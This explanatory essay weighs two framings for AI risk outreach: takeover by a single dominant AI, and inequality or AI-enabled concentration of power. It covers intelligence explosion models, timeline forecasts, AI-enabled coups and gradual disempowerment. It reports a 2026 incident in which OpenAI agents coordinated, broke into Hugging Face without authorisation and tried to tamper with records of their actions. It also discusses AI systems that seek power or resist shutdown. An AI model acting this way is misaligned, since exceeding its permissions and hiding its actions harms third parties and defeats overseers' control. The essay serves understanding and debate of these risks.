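# What AI risk outreach should be about: takeover by a single dominant AI, or inequality and concentrated power now

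## What are the two kinds of subject, and who is the audience?

AI risk outreach means persuading people outside a small field that artificial intelligence could do very serious damage and that they should help prevent it. University groups run talks and reading courses, charities brief officials, and campaigners organize petitions and protests. People in the field disagree about what to talk about first.

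An hour-long introductory talk to students could begin in one of two ways. The first starts with a company that builds an AI system better than any human at AI research. The system helps to build its successor, the successor does the same, and before long one system is so far ahead of every rival, human or machine, that nobody can overrule it. This is a takeover scenario, in which an AI system, or several acting together, takes control of the world from humans. The second starts with a handful of companies that own the most capable AI systems. Employers replace staff with those systems, money that used to go to wages goes to the owners, and the owners gain unchecked power over the economy, the state or public information. That last step is usually called concentration of power.

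Both talks may end with the same slide asking the audience to work on AI risk, but a listener who leaves after ten minutes will remember something different from each.

### One agency at the top

The first version draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He gave this agency the power to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

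A superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) would be a singleton if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans, but so would a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom even counted a moral code, provided that it spread everywhere, enforced itself and directed behaviour closely enough to coordinate a whole society. A singleton can therefore exist without an AI takeover, as in the case of the world republic. A takeover also might not produce a singleton, because the AI systems that pushed humans aside could go on fighting each other.

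A singleton isn't bad by definition either. Bostrom wrote that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral". His main argument for a good one was that it could solve problems that rival powers cannot solve among themselves, such as arms races. His main worry was that a bad one leaves no way out. When a single state goes wrong, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can use better-run societies as a model, but none of this is possible under a bad singleton.

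Bostrom's list of problems to avoid includes extreme inequality, in which a state, an elite group or an individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or to seize enormous resources. He added that this group might itself become a singleton. A talk about inequality and concentrated power can therefore also concern a single dominant power, as a talk about AI takeover does, but with people in control instead of a machine.

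### Three kinds of distance

The usual complaint about the first talk is that its subject is abstract and far in the future. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes a version of this complaint from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said he does not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he does not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has set foot on the planet, so he did not see how anyone could worry about it productively.

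Overpopulation on Mars is far in the future, it may never happen, and nobody can describe it in enough detail to act on it. The comparison is effective because it combines these three properties, but this also makes it a poor guide, since many subjects have one without the others.

A 25-year-old worker's pension is forty years away, but she knows roughly when it will start and what it will be for. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, described the opposite case. Speaking for himself, he saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. These events are close in time but deeply uncertain, and his remark gives little detail about them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) treats government overthrow on that timescale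 as an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover.

A detailed scenario can also be uncertain. *AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has dated chapters, an invented company called OpenBrain, and guesses about China's share of the world's computing power. It is specific enough for the group to compare with real events. In its August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group judged that reality was moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and conceded that the mid-2026 chapter, in which the Chinese government pulls its AI projects together, looked more like a miss. The detail makes the scenario easy to picture and possible to check, but it doesn't make it likely, since each added detail is one more thing that has to come true.

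The second talk has the same problem, even though it is about the present. "Concentration of power" is as abstract as "singleton", and a chart of market shares will not help a listener much. A clerk who lost a job to software is a concrete subject, but what the clerk's trade will look like in ten years is again uncertain.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also note that "near" and "far" can describe either an AI system or its consequences, and that the two can differ. They ask whether injustices from algorithms already in use could have very long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. If so, a talk about inequality can also concern the far future, without involving advanced AI. They treat extremity, meaning how large a harm is, as a separate dimension, so takeover is an extreme subject whether it is expected in 2027 or 2097.

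### How far off is "far-future"?

For takeover scenarios, even the claim about time is disputed, and more so since November 2026. Early that month METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a study of the company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a composite of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI itself. Outside readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

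Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. They warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors.

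*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that several of the group's forecasters moved to later dates during 2025, and that two of them moved back to earlier dates in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence comes in, but a recruiter who builds a talk around this quarter's date will probably have to rewrite it next quarter.

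The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a much slower forecast, from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) surveyed from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median date is 2047.

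Multiplying the figures to account for the condition gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and about 20% by 2039, though this is rough because medians do not strictly multiply. Thirteen years is a long time in politics, but a student who is 20 in 2026 will be 33 in 2039, still fairly early in a career.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts. An AI that does AI research well is a narrower milestone than a cheap substitute for nearly every office worker. But the AI Futures group also gives AI that can do all white-collar work a substantial chance before 2028, while the panel's median expert gives AGI only a one-in-four chance by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century.

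There are reasons to discount both, including the panel's timing, since it answered before METR's November report, and its record on short-run questions. Asked for the longest software task, in hours of expert human work, that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, the median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a measurement of just over three hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions over 18 months and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, though by less than superforecasters and the public.

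Naam argues against the fast view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using evidence from companies' use of AI on their own work. He argues that the length of real research tasks AI can handle inside OpenAI at 80% success grew dramatically more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Mother Jones noted that OpenAI's own study also found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. Not everyone who takes the fast view seriously accepts the new date. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

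Company leaders' forecasts are hard to treat as neutral evidence because some of them are also outreach. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he said two to three. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* also reports that he has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take the technology more seriously.

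Informed people disagree by decades about when an AI takeover might happen, so a speaker can't honestly tell an audience that it is a problem for their great-grandchildren, or that experts agree it will happen next year.

### The trouble with the labels

Writers have long sorted these subjects into "near-term" and "long-term" issues, and people in both groups have objected. In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, Thorburn and colleagues (2023) examined the common terms. "Near-term" belittles people who work on bias and discrimination by implying that they are short-sighted, and it is inaccurate because those problems will last for the foreseeable future. "Long-term" flatters the other side by implying foresight, and it may also be inaccurate, if systems that escape control do serious damage within a decade.

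Replacing the time words with "ethics" and "safety" does not help much. Some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI worry mainly about the long run, and reserving "safety" for extinction implies that discrimination does not affect the safety of the people who suffer it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, instead propose defining AI safety as any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and private concentrations of power.

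The labels also lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. The real disagreement was over whether work on the problem today is important and likely to achieve anything.

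"Present harms" is a plainer term. It covers damage from AI that is already occurring or clearly under way, such as lost jobs, discrimination or harm to children, and it implies nothing about how long the damage will last or how much it matters. But it has a weakness too, because loss of control is no longer purely a future matter. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot reliably stop or correct them. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was at least a small instance. The term also leaves room for subjects that fit neither talk neatly, such as gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in work, government and culture, with no single moment of takeover.

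Existential risk should also be distinguished from longtermism, though the two terms are often used together. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists have a special reason to care about existential risk, since so many future lives depend on avoiding it, but anyone who thinks AI might kill the people now alive has sufficient reason to care, whatever they believe about the long-run future.

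### Four audiences

Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to put first. Whether a framing works depends on what the speaker wants from the listener, and AI risk outreach has at least four kinds of listener.

Future researchers are mostly students and people early in their careers. The aim with them is community building, which means finding, persuading, training and keeping people who will work or campaign on a problem. A lecture that fails to interest 195 students but leads five to work in the field for twenty years has gone very well. A show of hands at the end or a survey of average opinion in the room would not measure that success.

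The number of people persuaded matters even less with policymakers (legislators, officials and their staff), since a speaker may need to convince only one committee chair. Outreach to them succeeds if it leads to a decision, such as a law requiring independent audits of AI companies, and if they remain willing to take the speaker's next call. That willingness depends on credibility, which a speaker can lose by giving a warning that looks foolish a year later.

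The general public is the one audience for which averages matter. Campaigners want salience, meaning how high people rank an issue among important problems, and then mobilisation, meaning that concerned people act, for example by signing a petition, joining a group or protesting. Salience is hard to predict and to measure. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* in August, the forecast's largest error concerned public salience. The survey the project had chosen as a yardstick showed no progress, although the forecasters' impression was that AI had become much more prominent over the year.

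People already working on present harms need separate treatment because they are colleagues or critics more than an audience. They include researchers on algorithmic bias, privacy advocates and other experts, and few of them want an introductory talk. Outreach to them succeeds if it leads to cooperation, perhaps a joint campaign for a rule that both sides want, even if they don't believe in a takeover. According to Thorburn and colleagues, many start out wary because they have seen people who worry about extinction dismiss their concerns as less serious, and they suspect those people of drawing away money and attention. Before cooperating, some would want an acknowledgement that talk of existential risk benefits the technology companies, whether or not the risk is real.

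## Why did outreach begin with a single dominant AI?

The people who first warned about advanced AI had a particular argument, and it ended with one AI in charge of the world. The best-known version comes from Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first organisations to work on the danger. It has four steps:

1. An AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each improved version is better at making the next.
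2. Its abilities grow so fast that no rival can close the gap. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The system uses that lead to become a singleton.
4. It then pursues goals that people did not choose, and these may leave no room for people.

A speaker who opens with this story takes on all four steps, and the evidence supports some of them better than others.

### Can an AI improve itself that fast?

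*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) traces the first step to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1966 Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all such work could design a better machine. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom turned the idea into a formula in which the speed of improvement equals the research effort divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. Once the AI does the research, effort rises with its intelligence, so intelligence grows exponentially if the difficulty stays constant. Bostrom also considered a case in which the difficulty falls as intelligence rises. The speed of improvement then grows with the square of intelligence, and the formula gives a thousandfold gain in just under 18 months and infinite intelligence at 18 months.

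Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the assumption about difficulty. Bostrom's evidence was Moore's law, the regular doubling of what computer chips can do, which he supposed had taken roughly constant effort. But economists found that keeping up the pace took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Research has also become harder in other fields. A billion dollars of drug research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

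He adds that a single slow component can hold back a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the work without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Intelligence also does not increase in proportion to hardware improvements. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

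In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the best reply. They concede that ideas get harder to find, but ask whether the research workforce would grow faster than the difficulty. When software does the research, each improvement to the software gives a company a larger or more able workforce, without the hiring and training that human researchers require.

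The two main quantities in their model are λ, which measures how much extra progress extra labour produces, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A raised to the power λ − β. The outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β. Each gain brings the next one sooner if r is above 1, but progress slows if r is below 1.

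Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average figures (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

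There are reasons to doubt these numbers. If extended, the equation reaches infinity after about 19 months, close to where Bostrom's curve did. Chan and colleagues accept that such models break down in the limit, since researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r also includes values below 1. The data come from years when computing power was growing quickly too, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from bigger computers. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which biases them downward.

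Computing power is probably the most serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether extra research labour can replace it. If it cannot, a million new automated researchers will spend their time waiting for the same chips. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. On the limited data available, software progress alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and it is unclear whether they do.

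Direct evidence of AI doing AI research has also emerged since Thorstad wrote. By Anthropic's own count, AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026. The share of its research and development that they completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can finish. Chan and colleagues judged in September that the gains had not reached the level needed for an explosion but were probably approaching it. METR's November study of Anthropic is further evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but it doesn't settle whether each speed-up leads to a larger one, as an explosion would require.

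Some defenders of the idea now claim less than Bostrom did. Thorstad complained in an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that some people promote a "weak" hypothesis, without accelerating growth or machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans, and say they never meant anything stronger. The abstract of *Rebooting the singularity*, a recent defence, refers only to "a period of rapid technological progress" once AI can contribute to AI research. Chan and colleagues keep the acceleration, but their definition, years of advances in months or less, doesn't require machines far more intelligent than humans.

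Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's evidence still holds. But the past year has made it harder to defend Thorstad's conclusion that nobody should place much confidence in an intelligence explosion, at least for the kind that Chan and colleagues describe.

### From a lead to control of the world

Suppose one developer is four months ahead of another, about the gap between the best closed models and openly available ones in an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. If both developers speed up tenfold and the follower stays four months behind, it will be missing more than three years of progress at today's rate. A modest lead could therefore become decisive even if the leader does nothing to hold the follower back.

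A slower intelligence explosion makes this step in the argument weaker. Bostrom expected superintelligence to arrive either within minutes, hours or days, or over months or years, and he acknowledged that a slower arrival gives other projects more time to compete. Followers may also copy the leader's methods. A large lead in software also doesn't immediately give the leader power over the physical world, where experiments, supply chains and regulators take time. However, Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of a domain where a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

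If nobody gains a decisive lead, the world may contain many powerful AI systems that keep one another in check. Bostrom thought in 2005 that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, partly because human societies had grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states, though he recognized that some technologies, such as cryptography, might make one harder to establish. A world with many AIs could still be unsafe for people, because the systems could cooperate against them.

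The attack on Hugging Face in July showed that AI agents can coordinate without permission. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cyber tests to complete separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They all belonged to one developer, so the incident is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would collude.

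The third step also requires the leading system to be capable of taking over. Bostrom described it as having "cognitive superpowers". Joe Carlsmith, in a 2021 report that does not rely on an intelligence explosion, instead listed more ordinary abilities such as hacking, making money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad replies that such abilities may not be enough, since even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably not cause an existential catastrophe. This is a good reason for caution about extinction, but it has less force against takeover, because a regime can hold power without killing everyone.

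Not all AI safety specialists accept the story either. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 of them, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Takeover by an AI with the wrong goals was the most common account of how a catastrophe might happen. Seven accepted it to some degree, two explicitly rejected it, and some of the others worried more about instability, extreme inequality or gradual disempowerment. Four thought a very fast takeoff likely and one thought it unlikely. The interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone, and nobody from Yudkowsky's institute took part, so these numbers are only a rough guide to views in the field.

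### Goals nobody chose

The last step depends on two claims from Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different goals give a system the same reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Together they explain why a capable system might seek power that nobody meant it to have, but they do not show how likely developers are to build such a system.

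The Hugging Face agents are some evidence here too, since they went beyond their assigned task and then tried to hide it. But developers might succeed in giving an AI exactly the goals they intended. The first three steps would still lead to a singleton that would serve whoever had written the instructions.

### 800,000 expected lives

A listener can doubt every step of the argument and still take its conclusion seriously. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives the conclusion about a 6% chance. Many advocates therefore base their case on how much is at stake.

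About 8 billion people are alive. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, for instance from 1% to 0.99%, saves 0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 expected lives. This is an average over possible outcomes, since the work has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everybody and otherwise makes no difference.

The calculation counts only people who already exist, so the case does not depend on the far future. It does assume that the extinction would otherwise happen within their lifetimes, since a disaster in 2130 would kill very few of them.

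In his interview, Thorstad said that donors can save lives today for about $5,000 each, or 800,000 lives for $4 billion. Cutting extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points would save about as many of the people alive today, on average. A programme that reliably did this for less money would do better, but nobody can measure a change that small. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that an extinction happens only once, so funders have no earlier cases to learn from, must rely on indirect signs of success, and may even fund work that raises the risk. Thorstad objects to moving money from well-tested charities to AI safety on such uncertain grounds.

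Outreach also led with takeover because few people were working on it, so one more could make a large difference. Jacob Haimes, who interviewed Thorstad, estimated that AI safety received about $180 million in 2024, while private investors put roughly $150 billion into AI, more than 800 times as much.

Recruiters also worried about which problems their recruits would end up working on. A student who comes in through a talk on biased hiring software may go on to work on that problem. This is useful work, but a recruiter who accepts the calculation above will feel that it leaves one fewer researcher for the larger problem. This worry depends on a guess about how people choose careers. For it to be justified, the recruiter also has to have ranked the problems correctly, which people working on present harms dispute.

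### Keeping extinction and dropping the philosophy

Many introductory talks added a moral argument, known as longtermism, about the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Neel Nanda's *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* (2022) proposed leaving it out. "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and "x-risk" is existential risk. Nanda worked full-time on AI safety and had recently joined Anthropic. He did not really consider himself a longtermist, but found that this made almost no difference to what he thought he should do.

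His shorter pitch needs only one of two claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, or that engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was probably 10–20%, with high uncertainty. He called both claims "really weird" and thought newcomers were right to be sceptical, so he wanted to ask them to accept as little else as possible, since they might reject any further claim.

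Nanda's case for the AI claim is also simpler than Bostrom's. Nanda argues that people are building something like a second intelligent species, and that the less intelligent species could end up like gorillas, which survive mostly because humans let them. The danger comes from systems that are superhuman at some important tasks, can plan, and understand how power would help them. The argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion within days or a single dominant AI.

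Commenters on the post disagreed about how much the philosophy matters. One argued that longtermism may be needed to show that AI is the most important problem rather than just a very important one, since somebody who already works on factory farming can agree that extinction would be terrible and still keep working on factory farming. Another wrote that a 1% risk is not enough without a good plan for reducing it, especially when careless work could make things worse. Nanda replied that most such disagreements depend on facts about the risk, and that the moral questions can come up later, once somebody accepts those facts.

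The philosophy matters more when choosing between kinds of catastrophe. If only present people count, a disaster that kills 99% of them, or 7.92 billion, is almost as bad as one that kills all 8 billion. A longtermist sees a vast difference, because the survivors might rebuild. Nanda accepted this and said he cared less about the distinction himself. So a speaker who leaves out future generations has less reason to insist on literal extinction and can spend more time on disasters that are easier to imagine.

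Nanda also saw a risk in his own proposal. People who join because of AI and pandemics might learn to care about those two problems without learning how to notice the next one, just as early effective altruists might have built a movement against global poverty that never took up longtermism. He thought the risk worth taking, as long as recruits learned about the wider questions later.

### *Superintelligence* and quiet persuasion

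Before 2014, Bostrom and members of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute had spent more than a decade discussing these ideas on mailing lists. That year Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, collected many of them in *Superintelligence*, published by a university press. Campos and Schiff credit the book with making AI risk considerably better known. It also gave academics a version of the ideas that they felt able to answer. Thorstad thought the singularity hypothesis was already losing popularity, but said he chose to criticize it because Bostrom and David Chalmers, another philosopher he respected, had defended it.

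Funding followed soon after. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new charity working on risks from advanced technology, and helped found OpenAI. The foundation Open Philanthropy started its AI risk programme in 2016 and had granted $330 million by 2023. AI was also improving quickly in those years, so it's hard to say how much of this the book caused.

Very little of the early effort went into public campaigns. Campos and Schiff explain this partly by advocates' view of the problem as a technical question of how to make a powerful AI share human values. The public cannot do much about an unsolved problem in computer science, whereas climate campaigners could ask people to change their habits or join a march. The founders also came from research and online intellectual circles and had little background in activism. And because a handful of companies did most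 of the important work on AI, persuading a few dozen people there might achieve more than persuading a million voters.

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), written while he worked at OpenAI, Richard Ngo adds that the movement was young and the risks it warned about were abstract. Many members also believed that the rest of the world would not act until it was too late, so it seemed necessary for a small group to have a plan. Outsiders saw people raising large sums and seeking influence in governments and companies, and could not easily tell whether their motives were good. Ngo lists forms of backlash, including hostile press coverage and criticism of billionaire funders, and recommends more work on informing the public.

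A later commenter on Ngo's post thinks he underestimated the downside of publicity. The commenter argues that, unless the electoral system changes, any issue that becomes prominent in the United States also becomes partisan, so campaigners have to weigh public attention against the chance of cross-party agreement. This is a reasonable defence of staying quiet, although the early advocates' reasons seem to have had more to do with who they were and how they saw the problem.

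Quiet persuasion did reach the people building AI. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, to Peter Thiel, who became its first investor. Ngo notes that AI safety advocates helped found three leading AI companies. Some people in the field consider this a success because those companies take the risks more seriously than their competitors. Others think the movement helped start the AI race it feared. Campos and Schiff compare the situation to environmental activists being close friends with oil executives.

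After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people could see for themselves what AI could do, and more advocates began campaigning openly. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the heads of the largest AI companies signed it. The statement did not mention self-improvement, singletons or future generations, much as Nanda had recommended a year earlier.

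## How are inequality and concentrated power connected to an AI takeover?

An AI that pursued exactly the goals its operators gave it could still leave the world with a singleton, run by a president or a chief executive. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, assumes that AI will be obedient but concedes that this is "a tall ask". The essay gives two reasons why AI could centralize power. With automation, rulers and owners need fewer workers, who then lose their leverage. A company whose AI speeds up its own research could also gain a decisive lead, the same lead that the takeover argument relies on. The essay treats automation, which doesn't require an intelligence explosion, as the main cause.

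The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, has helped make concentration of power through AI a subject in its own right. In 2025 he argued that AI might bring a century of progress in under ten years, and he listed concentration of power among the great challenges that would follow, along with destructive technologies, the governance of space and digital rights. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he counted it among the "existential-level issues". A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would destroy humanity's prospects even if it killed no one. MacAskill also noted that few people inside the leading companies shape the character of their AI systems. That character could matter a great deal if someone asks a system to help them seize power.

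### A coup without soldiers

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs many people's help. Soldiers have to occupy the ministries, police have to clear the streets, and officials have to keep collecting taxes for the new government. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly about a slower danger than an AI takeover, describes two ways that relying on human soldiers restrains rulers. A government that badly mistreats the people its soldiers come from risks the army overthrowing it or standing aside while others do. Soldiers can also refuse a particular order. AI systems that did the work of the army and police would weaken both checks, and they could help a government predict unrest and suppress it early.

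The research organisation Forethought's 2025 report *AI-enabled coups* examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. In the report's scenario, AI becomes able to do the work of soldiers, spies and administrators, and a head of state, general or company executive gains control of the systems that do this work. The group then acts before anyone can take the systems away, without the cooperation that earlier plotters needed from people in those jobs.

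Even a well-meaning government might install AI systems that could be used for a coup, without intending to stage one. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, provided that somebody successfully controls them, do not build their own power bases, take part in corruption or challenge their superiors. Any government would find these qualities attractive.

The argument rests on how governments have held power in the past and on abilities that AI does not fully have. An AI system that writes excellent software cannot physically occupy a television station, so people plotting a coup would need large numbers of autonomous weapons or enough human soldiers willing to follow them. Other states and companies might also have capable AI systems of their own.

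A successful AI-enabled coup would suggest that AI does what people tell it, since a system able to take over a country would have handed it to the person who gave the order. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* agreed, but did not accept that a higher risk of human takeover therefore means a lower risk of AI takeover. If the chance of a human takeover rises by ten percentage points, the chances of an AI takeover and of no takeover must fall by ten points in total. The commenter expected that drop to come disproportionately from the chance of no takeover.

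The commenter reasoned that plotters have to trust their AI systems to seize power and can't easily use people to keep those systems under control. A system with hidden goals would not need to defeat an army that a general had already put under its command. This is probably the most direct link between concentrated power and AI takeover, and it doesn't depend on how income is distributed.

### Losing influence when nobody seizes it

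The main danger described in *Gradual Disempowerment* could arise without a plot or a sudden jump in what AI can do. Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Firms and governments also depend on people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

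In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. When workers spend their wages, they show firms what to produce. If AI does the work, wages will no longer be households' main source of money. Firms would then have less reason to make what households want, unless there were far more redistribution than any country has tried.

A firm that disliked handing work to AI would struggle to avoid it. It takes years to train a human expert, but a company can copy a trained AI for the cost of the computing power. Employers must also pay minimum wages and payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, while AI has few equivalent costs. A manager who insists on checking every decision may lose to a competitor who doesn't, so firms hand over decisions as well as tasks.

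Governments could also come to depend less on their citizens. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Its government has less need of productive citizens, and it can spend the money on keeping the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect that taxes on AI profits could have the same effect as oil revenue.

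This makes redistribution only a partial remedy. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, it solves the problem of poverty, but citizens now rely on the state for money, and it no longer needs their taxes. Their safety then depends on the state continuing to act in their interest.

The comparison with oil is imperfect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and it remained one, so good institutions can survive large revenues that citizens did not earn. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes. Retired people are another partial counterexample, since governments treat them fairly well without needing their labour. However, they vote, and governments do need their children's labour.

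Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people might be richer than ever but have less and less say over what the economy does, and a severe one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some can no longer afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out the severe version as a flowchart, from capable AI through widespread use and lost jobs to people who cannot pay for basic survival. It places much of the remedy late in that chain, in managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. Labour ministries and welfare offices already do this kind of work, which is one reason people who work on present harms may find the subject familiar.

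People who take the slow danger seriously may also expect a fast one. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, found it highly plausible that the world could go from business as usual to superhuman AI systems running amok in less than a month.

The weakest part of the gradual story is how it expects people to behave. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that society in such scenarios slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people respond to what they think is happening as much as to what is happening. Customers who believe their bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who expect AI to replace them could strike, or vote for a party that promises to ban AI, long before most of them have lost their jobs.

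Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they expect companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, and automated security forces to make protest less effective. Who is right may depend on timing, since a general strike is a serious threat only while employers still need workers. Jedlička doesn't assume a good outcome either. He thinks the worst disruption might come from conflict over AI that people expect but haven't built yet.

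### Small harms and a large shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed another way familiar harms could end in catastrophe. She calls the usual takeover story "decisive" because one abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In "accumulative" risk, by contrast, many smaller disruptions together weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total is dangerous.

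Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals hack household devices and link them into networks to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Universal basic income has failed because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

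AI-driven cyberattacks then black out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on what has happened. Governments busy with crises at home fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Inequality is one of the reasons society can't recover from the blackouts in this story, though it doesn't cause them.

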